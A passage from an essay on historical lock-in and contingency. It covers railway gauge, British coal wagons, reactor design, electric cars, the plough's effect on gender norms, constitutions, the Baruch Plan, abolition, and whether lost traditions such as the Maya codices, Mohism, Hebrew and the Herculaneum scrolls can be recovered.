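The role of chance is clearer for railway gauge, the distance between the two rails. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he was used to it from a coal tramway near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Many early railways in Britain, Europe and North America copied the Liverpool line, and over half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, who wrote *Path Dependence*, thinks the history of gauge might have been very different if the other team had won,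 or if Stephenson had learned his trade at almost any other mine.

Engineers have usually favoured a broader railway gauge than Stephenson's. Many would choose one today if they could start again, but they don't think the improvement would justify the cost of conversion. Stephenson's gauge has lasted about two centuries and is probably a little worse than the best option, so on its own it resembles QWERTY.

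The greater loss came from having several gauges at once. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) models railway builders who care about compatibility with their neighbours. Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, they gain little from matching distant lines. Each new line copies the one next to it, so two regions can settle on different gauges. The difference causes no trouble until the regions meet, but by then each has a lot of track to convert. By the 1860s, North America had nine regions that each had a common gauge, according to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert, 2000). Growing traffic between the regions then gave the companies a reason to standardise.

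On 31 May 1886, railways across the American South stopped their trains. Over the next 36 hours, workers narrowed 13,000 miles of track from 5 feet to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern standard for trains to run between the two networks. The southern companies were running a cartel, which probably made it easier to agree on a date.

Even a successful conversion doesn't guarantee that users gain much. After this one, freight moved from steamships to the railways, but research published by the Cato Institute finds no sign that the change increased total shipments by 1890. Four years may have been too short, or the cartel may have kept the benefit, since its prices did not fall.

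The South's conversion also strengthened the position of Stephenson's gauge. Railways have often coordinated on a common gauge, but *Path Dependence* records no significant part of the world where they used the opportunity to adopt a new and better one. They always settled on one of the earliest gauges, because some of the track already had it. Where regions with different gauges had grown too large before anyone saw the need for a common one, the differences remained. Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes breaks of gauge at national borders and within India and Australia as expensive burdens on commerce. In Spain, an estimated cost of $5 billion long prevented conversion.

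Puffert doesn't blame market failure for most of this loss, because early builders thought they were serving local traffic and could not foresee a continental network. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, that part of the loss is second-degree path dependence, which people regret later but could not reasonably have avoided.

### Britain's coal wagons

British railways are also a stronger example of lock-in to an inferior technology. They carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. Many of the wagons belonged to collieries and other private owners, and regulation required the railways to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, so no company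 gained by switching to larger wagons on its own.

*Path Dependence* reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons, arguing that they saved coal users the expense of hauling deliveries by road. Scott replied that few users benefited from small deliveries. The small wagons finally disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and mines following the Second World War.

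If Scott is right, people understood this large loss for decades and failed to prevent it. It is less certain that this was an avoidable mistake in the strict third-degree sense, because he did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier. Still, political difficulty is a rather weak excuse for a system that wasted so much money.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. *Path Dependence* summarises Robin Cowan's 1990 argument that this light-water design won because of temporary circumstances. Engineers adapted it from nuclear submarine reactors. During the Cold War, the American government cared more about demonstrating peaceful nuclear power quickly than about finding the most efficient reactor. Experience with light water then made it the sensible choice for later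 stations.

It is plausible that light water's win was contingent, since the Navy's needs were not those of an electricity company. Whether light water was worse is much harder to assess. Cowan thought there were scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs *might* have been superior with the same amount of development. Comparing today's reactors can't test this, because light water has had far more operating experience. A comparison on paper favors the alternatives, because nobody has yet discovered the faults of a reactor that hasn't been run for decades.

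Some rivals survived on a smaller scale. Canada and India run reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and in December 2023 China began commercial operation of a reactor cooled by helium gas. Engineers can still build these displaced designs, but a few new plants can't show what they would have become after sixty years as the world's main reactor. There is therefore reasonable evidence that light water's win was contingent and durable, but not that light water was inferior.

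### Petrol and electric cars

The electric car is the most prominent losing technology to have come back. In 1900 American factories made more electric cars than petrol cars, and more steam cars than either. By the 1920s petrol cars had almost the whole market. Electric cars were quiet and didn't need cranking by hand. But their heavy lead batteries gave them a short range, and much of the country had nowhere to charge them, while drivers of petrol cars could carry spare fuel in a can.

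Historians disagree about how easily electric cars could have won. David Kirsch, in *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History* (2000), disputes that bad batteries decided the outcome and attributes much of it to how people organised and used the early vehicles. Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen (2021) emphasise infrastructure, estimating that most American manufacturers would probably have chosen electric cars if electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. No individual carmaker could have electrified the countryside that much sooner, so the outcome depended less on an early choice than the railway gauge did, which followed one inventor's habits.

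In 1910, a petrol car was better for someone who lived far from a power station, so people who bought one did not necessarily make a mistake. The petrol car's advantage then grew as manufacturers improved engines and petrol stations spread across the country. Eventually, customers who would have preferred an electric car if history had gone differently had good reason not to buy one.

Electric cars returned in large numbers about a century later, and in 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, counting plug-in hybrids. Governments helped with subsidies and emissions rules, but the lithium-ion battery, which companies first developed for portable electronics, was at least as important. People had never forgotten how to power a car with an electric motor, so engineers had to improve the technology rather than rediscover it.

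The delay meant more exhaust fumes, carbon dioxide and dependence on oil, but the choices of 1900–1920 can't be blamed for all the harm from a century of petrol. Electric cars would still have needed better batteries, and early power stations mostly burned coal. How much harm the delay caused depends on how much sooner good batteries would have arrived if millions of drivers had been paying for them, which nobody knows.

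### What it took to reverse course

In each of these histories, replacing an established design took more than showing individual users a better option. The southern railways changed together, the coal wagons disappeared once a single owner controlled both the mines and the trains, and electric cars needed new batteries and new rules. *Path Dependence* describes a similar pattern in farming. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field often kills these insects, so a whole district may have to switch together. In some places, reliance on chemicals broke down only when new pests arrived or old ones became resistant.

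People also seem more likely to replace an inferior technology when the gain is large. They tolerated a keyboard that may be a few per cent too slow and a gauge that is somewhat too narrow, but eventually gave up the much more wasteful wagons. This partly supports the sceptics, since it suggests that the errors most likely to last are the ones that do least harm. Even so, the wagons lasted more than thirty years after Veblen complained about them, and replacing them required the state to buy two industries.

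All the reversals also relied on an alternative that people still understood. Railway workers already knew how to run trains on the northern gauge, and other countries were using large coal wagons. These cases therefore don't show whether a society can return to an option after losing the knowledge of it.

### The problem with famous examples

Historians did not choose these cases at random. QWERTY became famous because it stuck and looked odd, whereas nobody writes much about a clumsy standard that its users dropped after five years. Someone who knows of five bad designs that lasted can't tell whether they are five out of ten or five out of ten thousand. David called his QWERTY story "simply illustrative" and left open how much of the world works the same way, though he believed there were many more such cases to find.

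People who admire a losing design also tend to exaggerate its merits, as happened with Dvorak's Navy study and Sony's Betamax video format. As *Path Dependence* recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis found substantial evidence that Betamax was no better than VHS for ordinary consumers, though many people remember it as the better format. Early Betamax cassettes were too short to record a whole American football game. VHS may still have won through path dependence, because suppliers backed it when they saw others doing so.

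A fairer test would list contests without looking at their results, then count how many ended with a worse design still in place decades later. Puffert's work on railway gauge comes closest, because it covers many regions, including both those that converted and those that didn't. But railways are only one technology, and they are unusually expensive to rebuild. The four famous cases can show that lock-in is possible and how it works, but not how likely the next technology is to lock in.

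The selection of examples can also hide losses. To argue that the wrong design won, a historian needs to know enough about the loser to compare the two. Dvorak left a patent, and the broad-gauge railways left track and timetables. If nobody developed an alternative, or if every record of it is gone, the winner looks like the only way to do things, and historians have no case to study. The known examples may therefore make bad designs seem to stick more often than they do, while leaving out the losses that are hardest to reverse.

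## Do technologies and founding institutions fix what later people value?

An early choice might lock in values by shaping what later people believe, or by keeping laws and powers in place after most people have stopped sharing the beliefs behind them. Lasting a long time isn't enough, since a keyboard layout or railway gauge can last a century without changing anyone's idea of right and wrong.

### Winner's two claims

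In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known case that technology can be political. He claimed that a design can settle a dispute within a community, so the winning side no longer has to argue for what it wants. He also claimed that some technologies require a certain political order, or at least fit one much better than others.

Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a political order was the atomic bomb. A country that owns one needs a strict chain of command to prevent unauthorized use, whatever its citizens think of hierarchy. But Winner also distinguished between the order a technology needs internally and the order it needs in the society around it. Britain, France and India run their nuclear forces as strict hierarchies and still hold elections, so the bomb supports his claim about internal order much better than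 it supports a claim about society as a whole.

His main example of a design that settles a dispute was a set of low bridges on Long Island.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Robert Moses controlled much of the road and park building in New York from the 1920s to the 1960s. Robert Caro wrote in his 1974 biography, *The Power Broker*, that Moses told his engineers to build the bridges over his Long Island parkways too low for buses, which would keep poorer people, many of them black, away from the new public beach at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Caro and concluded that about 200 overpasses still enforced one man's prejudices.

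The sociologist Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two conversations Caro had decades after the event. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion about the motive. Joerges found no earlier source. He also pointed out that authorities throughout the United States banned buses and lorries from parkways, with apparently one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Higher bridges would have cost a lot and admitted only vehicles that were already banned.

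Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, later measured the bridges. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) quotes his results. The 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway have an average clearance of 2.73 metres, compared with 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on three other New York parkways of the 1920s. The comparison seems fair because those three parkways run through Westchester County, and Campanella told Newsday that Moses was trying to copy the county's parkways (*Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism*). Campanella had doubted the story, but he concluded that Shapiro was probably right.

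His figures show that Moses built unusually low bridges, but they are much weaker evidence of his reasons. Koppelman's bridge was eleven feet (3.35 metres) high at the kerb, which he thought was too low for a bus. The other three parkways all have average clearances below that. If eleven feet was too low for buses, they couldn't have used those roads either.

Joerges's point about the ban on buses is weaker than it looks, because a later government could repeal the ban in a day but would have to rebuild the bridges before buses could run. Low bridges therefore make the exclusion of buses harder to reverse, even if they have no effect while the ban lasts. This is the most plausible version of Winner's claim, and it doesn't depend on what Moses intended. *The Public Thing*, a later essay on the debate, also rejects the bridge story but accepts that artefacts can have unplanned political consequences.

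The bridges also probably did not determine who went to the beach. Joerges notes that ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so black New Yorkers could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, yet Jones Beach stayed white. Moses's veto of a railway branch to Jones Beach may well have mattered more. In 1951 he blamed an 80-cent fare for sending poorer families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

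Even if Caro was right about everything, the bridges would show only that a prejudice built into a structure can outlast the person who held it. Nobody has shown that they made later New Yorkers more prejudiced. Racial segregation lost its legal support and most of its public support while the bridges stood, so values changed even though the design did not, as with the browser cookie.

### The plough and the place of women

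The best-known evidence that a technology can change values over many centuries concerns farming. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that a society's ideas about women's work go back to the tools its ancestors farmed with. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it. It also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children usually did, and is hard to combine with looking after small children. Men therefore did more of the farming where people used ploughs, and women did more of it where people used hoes and digging sticks. Boserup thought that ploughing societies came to see the home as a woman's natural place and still believed this after most people had stopped farming.

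Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, using a database that describes 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with data on the plough, 159 had it. The researchers matched the groups to a map of 7,612 living languages and a map of the world's population to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors ploughed. A country where that share is 60% scores 0.6.

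They first checked that women farmed less in societies that used the plough. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women do), the plough lowers the score by 0.88 points, after adjusting for factors such as climate and political complexity. This is a large effect, since the standard deviation across all groups is about 1, but the plough and the adjustments together explain only 14% of the variation. The plough made no clear difference to women's share of cooking, fetching water or trading.

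Alesina and colleagues found that today, where more people have ancestors who ploughed, fewer women have paid jobs or own firms, and more people say that men have a better right to scarce jobs. Women's participation in the workforce is roughly 15 percentage points lower in a country where everybody's ancestors ploughed than in one where nobody's did.

These correlations could arise if societies that already favoured men were quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, the researchers compared cereals that benefit greatly from ploughing with cereals that benefit less. Wheat, barley and rye need a lot of land prepared quickly, on deep and fairly level soil, while sorghum and millet can grow on thin or sloping soil. Farmers have grown both groups since the Neolithic, get similar yields from them and turn them into similar foods. A region's suitability for wheat rather than millet therefore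 affected whether people ploughed, but their opinions about women could not have affected the soil. Societies in places suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants have less equal gender norms today. The method works only if the soil did not affect those norms in any other way, for instance by encouraging a certain kind of state or religion.

Alesina and colleagues also asked whether beliefs had persisted, or only laws and industries that make it harder for women to work. They studied people born in Europe or the United States to immigrant parents, who grew up under the laws and labour markets of the country where they were born. Those whose ancestors ploughed still had less equal views of men and women, and the women among them were less likely to work. Parents seem to have passed something on, although families from different countries also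 differ in education, money and religion.

If all this is right, a farming tool has influenced moral beliefs for longer than any railway gauge has lasted, but it is still a poor example of an early *choice* shaping values. The soil evidence is convincing because geography, rather than anyone's decision, largely determined who adopted the plough. The stronger that evidence is, the less the outcome seems to have depended on choice. A village with good wheat land would probably have adopted the plough whatever its elders decided.

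These values also changed a great deal in Europe and North America in the late twentieth century, though most people there have ploughing ancestors. The study measures differences between societies, which can last even if every society changes in the same direction, so an old influence can remain detectable without preventing people from changing their minds.

### Why the plough result may be too good

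The economist Morgan Kelly has argued that the results of many studies like this one are much less certain than reported. Neighbouring countries resemble each other in hundreds of ways, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If a researcher has data on 100 countries in five regions, and the countries within each region are practically identical, there are effectively only five observations. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the true margin of error is √20, or about 4.5, times what the researcher calculates. A result that looks four standard errors from zero is actually less than one standard error away, too close to distinguish from chance.

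In a 2019 working paper, Kelly examined 27 studies of historical persistence from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random noise that varied smoothly across the map, as climate does, and the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he applied simple checks for geographic trends to 25 such studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2025), Timothy Conley and Kelly recommend that researchers control for broad geographic trends, treat a few large regions as the independent units, and check whether artificial noise explains the outcome as well as their proposed cause does.

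The plough study is clearly open to this criticism. Almost all of Europe ploughed and almost none of sub-Saharan Africa did, and Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that their results might reflect some other difference between regions like these. They respond by comparing people within the same country, and even ethnic groups within the same district. This removes much of the problem, because the groups being compared share a place and a government. There may be thousands of immigrants' children in the study, but they are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually be, because their plough ancestry depends on where their parents came from, and those countries are neighbours too.

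The finding that women did less farm work in ploughing societies is the best supported. Alesina and colleagues found a slightly larger effect, 1.14 points, in a smaller sample that anthropologists had assembled by choosing one society from each of 186 clusters of related cultures. It also seems likely that families pass on some beliefs about women's work for generations after they move. I am much less confident in the estimate of 15 percentage points, or that the plough itself was the cause rather than something else about the old wheat-growing lands of Europe and Asia.

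### How long constitutions last

The founders of a state usually try to fix its values, but even the text of their constitution usually doesn't last. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and found a mean lifespan of about 17 years. Half have ended by the age of 18, and about 19% reach 50. If the risk of ending stayed constant with age, about 15% would reach 50, so the risk falls only a little for constitutions that survive their early years.

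Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if more groups took part in writing them, if they are more detailed, and if they are easier to amend. The last finding is a problem for founders who want to control the future by making their constitution rigid. When circumstances change, people who can't amend one part of it may have to replace all of it.

MacAskill gives a more general reason for such failures in his essay for Forethought. Founders die, can't precisely determine the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that will reliably represent their goals once they are gone.

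However, how long a constitution lasts is a poor guide to how long its founding values last, because values can outlast a constitution or change while it remains in force. France has replaced its constitution more than a dozen times since 1791, but its courts still apply the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789. The United States has kept one constitution for over two centuries, but that constitution originally protected slavery and now prohibits it.

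Some founders go further and forbid certain amendments. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949, often called the eternity clause. It bars any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy or the federal system, however large the majority. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in fewer than a fifth of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, but in more than half of those from 1989 to 2013.

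An unamendable clause stops a lawful majority only as long as judges and officials enforce it. Honduras made its ban on presidential re-election unamendable in 1982. In 2015 its Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the sitting president won another term two years later. A country can also replace its constitution, and Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law expressly allows this. Unamendable clauses are probably most useful against a government that wants to dismantle democracy while appearing to obey the law, because it would have to break the law openly.

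In March 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery by prohibiting any later amendment that gave Congress power to abolish it in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The Corwin Amendment is unlikely to have saved slavery after a Union victory, but in peacetime it would have given slaveholders another legal means of defending it.

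### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear technology had a founding moment too, and one proposal for governing it was abandoned within a few years. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. It could inspect any country, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

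The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan needed Soviet consent. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

In 1946 only one country had nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. An inspector could have hoped to account for nearly all the bomb material in the world. Today nine countries have thousands of warheads between them, so although the text of the plan survives, it would be harder to carry out now.

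Whether this was a lock-in event depends on how likely the plan was to succeed. If the chance of international control fell from 30% in early 1946 to almost none by 1950, the world lost a great deal, but if it started at 2%, there was little to lose. The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the Soviet Union, while few American politicians would have given up their country's bombs first. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), found that radical schemes of this kind had broad support in those years, but that the support was often tenuous or cynical.

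A better opportunity may have come earlier, in 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone had used it. He hoped this would prevent an arms race, but they refused. Telling the Soviets then would have damaged trust less later, although Soviet spies were already reporting on the project and Stalin might have built a bomb regardless.

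The failure of the plan fixed an arrangement of power more than it fixed people's values. In August 1945, about 85% of Americans told Gallup they approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. By 2015, 56% told the Pew Research Center that the bombings had been justified. Americans became less comfortable with using nuclear weapons, but their government still kept thousands of them.

### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

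Slavery existed in most large agricultural societies for thousands of years, and today every country prohibits it. If abolition could easily have failed, the moral beliefs that people now take for granted depend on luck.

Drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the campaign to abolish slavery could have failed. A small number of Quakers began the organised campaign in the eighteenth century, when few others considered abolition a practical question. In Brown's account, the British movement owed a lot to the American Revolution, which made both sides keen to prove their moral superiority. Without that conflict, the campaign might have started much later or stayed small.

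The economic evidence also supports MacAskill, because Britain would not have acted against the slave trade and slavery as it did if it had simply been following its economic interest. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that Britain's slave colonies were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. When Britain freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

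The case against contingency goes back to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), where Williams argued that the sugar colonies were in decline and that British industrialists had come to prefer free trade to protecting planters. Drescher's figures badly damaged the claim about decline. In a broader version of the argument, which holds up better, industrial economies need educated workers who can change jobs, and a growing class of wage earners has its own reasons to oppose slavery. But Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slavery in the American South was highly profitable just before the Civil War, and both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ran factories and mines with forced labour.

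Historians who doubt that abolition was contingent can also point out that several places moved against slavery at about the same time. Vermont banned it for adults in 1777, the enslaved people of Haiti began their revolution in 1791, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. Haiti is especially important because enslaved people everywhere had reason to revolt, with or without Quaker arguments. But these events influenced one another, so counting them as independent evidence repeats the mistake that Kelly found in the persistence studies. British diplomacy and warships also caused much of the later spread of abolition.

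Somebody would probably have attacked slavery on moral grounds eventually, but the date and completeness of its abolition were much less certain. Suppose the prohibition lasts a thousand years and would otherwise have come a century later. Its contingency in MacAskill's framework is then only one tenth, yet the campaigners still prevented a hundred years of slavery, starting with the roughly 800,000 people whom Britain freed. If a general prohibition would never otherwise have come, the contingency is one. The historical evidence can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because there is no second industrial world without a British abolition movement to compare with ours. Failed moral movements, such as the Mohists of ancient China, don't help much either, since nobody knows what they would have achieved if they had succeeded.

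### Does competition choose the values?

Allan Dafoe offers the strongest reason to think that early designers matter less than they appear to. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that military and economic competition selects both technologies and the social arrangements that go with them, a view he calls military–economic adaptationism. On this view, societies that adopt more powerful tools and more effective institutions grow richer, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Inventors and founders can choose freely, but their choices last only if they are competitive.

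A norm that makes states grow slightly faster can overtake a dominant norm if the advantage lasts. Suppose states with norm A hold 99% of the world's power, states with norm B hold 1%, and B makes a state's power grow 1% a year faster. After *t* years, the ratio of B's power to A's is (1/99) × 1.01ᵗ, so B catches up after about 460 years. With a 3% advantage, it takes about 155 years. A 99-to-1 lead would be unbeatable in many markets with increasing returns, but here it only delays the point at which B overtakes A.

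Japan's rulers restricted guns in the seventeenth century, and the policy survived for two hundred years while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy. The earlier choice had been real, but it depended on having no serious rivals. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer case of rivalry limiting choice, since neither superpower dared to go without them while the other might have them.

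Dafoe thinks that historians who study particular inventions over a few years will see plenty of human choice, while those who study whole societies over centuries will see much less. This reconciles much of the evidence, since competition can explain why nearly every modern state has mass schooling and an efficient tax system without determining whether its trains run on a broad or a narrow gauge.

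But selection between values is weak when they make little difference to power. If norm B's advantage is only 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600 years to catch up, longer than any state or constitution has lasted. Many moral questions may have little bearing on power. For example, countries could differ widely in how they treat animals or regard the dead, with hardly any effect on their armies or economies.

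Competition can also spread values that had nothing to do with winning. Britain owed its naval supremacy to its money, shipyards and sailors, and would probably have had it without an abolition movement. Because it happened to have one, it used its navy against the slave trade. Spain conquered much of the Americas with the help of steel, horses, local allies and European diseases, and brought Catholicism with it. A Protestant or Muslim power with the same advantages would have brought a different religion, and hundreds of millions of people in Latin America might now hold different beliefs about God, marriage and the family.

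## When is a lost alternative gone for good?

Spanish priests in the Americas also tried to erase the religions that Catholicism replaced. How far they succeeded bears on the argument's third premise, that later generations can't recover what early choices shut out. A lost way of life or technology can leave behind objects, written records, people with the relevant skills, or a community that still lives by it. These often disappear at different times, and the chances of recovery depend on which remain.

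| Alternative | Objects | Records | Skills | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya books | Four books, many stone inscriptions | A friar's notes on the script | Nobody could read the script | Millions of Maya, but no scribes |
| Mohism, an ancient Chinese school | Almost none | 53 of 71 chapters | None | None |
| Hebrew as an everyday language | Not applicable | A large literature | Many readers and writers | Yes, but it spoke other languages at home |
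| The Herculaneum scrolls | Hundreds of burnt rolls | No other copies of the texts identified so far | Scholars can read the Greek | The philosophical schools are gone |
| Roman concrete | Many buildings and harbours | An incomplete recipe | Partly lost | No Roman builders |

### The Maya books

In July 1562 Diego de Landa, the head of the Franciscan order in Yucatán, held a public ceremony of punishment in the town of Maní. According to Archaeology's *Acts of Faith* (2025), the fires there destroyed 27 codices, folding bark-paper books that recorded Maya ritual. The Spanish destroyed more than 100 codices over the colonial period, and at most four exist today. Some scholars think there were once thousands, but there is little evidence for any total.

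*Reproduction of the Codices* points out that, besides fire, the books were lost because their materials were fragile and the peoples of the region did not mean to keep them indefinitely. But a society with working scribes can copy a worn-out book or write a new one. The Spanish campaign made both impossible by wiping out the writing system as well as the books.

The four surviving Maya codices consist mostly of almanacs, prophecies and astronomical tables. None is a chronicle like those the Spanish official Alonso de Zorita reported seeing in the Guatemalan highlands in 1540, which supposedly covered more than 800 years. Stone monuments preserve some of the history of Maya kings, but nobody can reconstruct the chronicles from the surviving codices. Archaeologists have found other codices in tombs, but the paper has rotted, leaving lumps of plaster and flakes of paint.

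Scholars did recover the ability to read the script, with help from Landa himself. He had asked Maya speakers to write down glyphs for the sounds of the Spanish alphabet, and in 1566 he described the results in a book now available in English as *Yucatan Before and After the Conquest*. UNC Libraries' *Diego de Landa (1524–1579)* calls it the best surviving description of Maya writing from his era. Many later scholars dismissed his "alphabet" because the script isn't alphabetic. In the 1950s the Soviet linguist Yuri Knorozov realised that Landa's informants had written signs for syllables that sounded like the names of Spanish letters. Scholars can now read most Maya inscriptions, partly because millions of people still speak Mayan languages. Landa's partial record and the surviving languages were enough to make the script readable again, but they could not restore what the burned books contained.

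### Mohism

In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught that people should care about everyone impartially instead of favouring their own family and state. He judged policies by whether they made people richer, more numerous and better governed, so he condemned wars of conquest and expensive funerals. His followers formed a disciplined organisation that helped small states withstand sieges. In one ancient account, about 180 of them died alongside their leader because he had promised to hold a city.

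Mohism rivalled Confucianism for roughly two centuries and then disappeared after the Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC. Fifty-three of the 71 chapters of the *Mozi* survive, largely because Daoists included the book in their canon. Few people studied it closely again until the eighteenth century. By then copyists had garbled the chapters on logic, geometry and optics so badly that A. C. Graham's reconstruction of them, *Later Mohist Logic, Ethics and Science*, did not appear until 1978.

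Mohist doctrine is therefore mostly still available, but the organisation is gone, and so is the knowledge of how it persuaded members to live by a rule as demanding as impartial care. A reader can find Mozi's argument for the rule in an afternoon, but would learn little from the text about how to raise a child to follow it.

### Dying languages and the return of Hebrew

People speak about 7,000 languages, and linguists consider roughly 40% of them endangered. Lyle Campbell and colleagues estimated in 2013 that a language dies about every three months. In 2022 Lindell Bromham and colleagues predicted that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and that about 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by the end of the century.

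Hebrew shows that a language can return. People had stopped speaking it at home by about the fourth century AD, and it had no native speakers until the 1880s, when Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his wife brought up their son in Hebrew in Jerusalem. By the end of the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave Hebrew as their main language, and millions of people now speak it as their first language.

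But Hebrew had advantages that most dying languages lack. Jews had gone on using it for prayer, scholarship, letters and some trade, so the first modern speakers already knew thousands of words. Immigrants to Palestine also spoke Yiddish, Arabic, Russian and many other languages, and needed a common one. No other language was yet dominant among them, so the network benefit that usually protects a dominant language helped Hebrew. The revived language also differs from the old one. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann considers it a hybrid of Hebrew and Yiddish, though many of his colleagues think this goes too far.

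Revival from written records alone is much harder. The language of the Wampanoag people in Massachusetts had no fluent speakers for more than a century. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird began to reconstruct it from a 1663 Bible translation, old deeds and letters, and comparison with related languages. Her daughter grew up speaking it, the first child to do so in generations. The revival took trained linguists, decades of work and an unusually large archive. If a language dies before anyone writes it down or records it, the community has nothing from which to revive it.

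### The Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library in the Roman town of Herculaneum. The heat carbonised the scrolls, which preserved them but left them too brittle to unroll. Excavators began to find them in 1752, and the following year the priest Antonio Piaggio came to work on a machine that slowly pulled the layers apart. As Adnkronos' *I segreti della biblioteca perduta di Ercolano* explains, scholars opened hundreds of scrolls with such devices and recovered works that would otherwise be unknown, but they also did a lot of damage.

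The Herculaneum scroll PHerc. 1667 was damaged particularly badly. Attempts to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s destroyed its outer layers. The core that remained was about 8 cm high, out of an original 19–24 cm, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026). Kolirin's *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* (2026) reports that scholars gave the scroll a readability score of zero in the 1980s.

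In June 2026, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues announced in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* that they had read everything that remains of this scroll without opening it. They scanned it with intense X-rays at a particle accelerator in Grenoble, recording details as small as 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre. Software traced the rolled sheet through the scan, people corrected its mistakes, and the software then produced a flattened image of the sheet.

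Finding the ink was harder, because both the ink and the burnt papyrus are mostly carbon. The researchers trained a neural network to detect subtle signs of ink. It examines only tiny patches and had no training on letters or words, which makes it much less likely to invent plausible text. Nine specialists in ancient papyri then transcribed and checked the writing. In another scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, the ink is directly visible in the scan, so the researchers could also compare the network's readings with the visible ink.

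They recovered the lower parts of 22 columns, each with up to 12 lines. About 4% of the surviving surface (33 of 860 square centimetres) has ink that nobody can securely decipher. The text is probably a Stoic work on ethics from around the second century BC, and its last column names Aristocreon, a nephew of the Stoic Chrysippus. Ancient writers credited Chrysippus with more than 700 books, none of which survives complete, so even a damaged treatise from his circle is valuable. But the reading is "complete" only for what remains of the scroll, which has lost more than half its height and the outer layers that earlier scholars tried to unroll.

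The collection has 659 catalogue entries for unopened material, and Angelotti and colleagues think 179 of these may be complete or nearly complete scrolls. They estimate that those 179 alone contain 21,000–36,000 columns of writing. Every text that scholars have identified from the library so far survives in no other source. Rzeczpospolita's *Przełom w badaniach nad Herkulanum. Sztuczna inteligencja odczytała starożytny zwój* reports that about 45 scrolls and fragments had been scanned by June, and that the team had just unwrapped another scroll with around 140 columns. Federica Nicolardi, who leads the project's papyrologists, told Adnkronos that finer scans take more time and money, that some layers are so compressed that they are very hard to separate, and that the ink-detection models need to work better on scrolls they weren't trained on.

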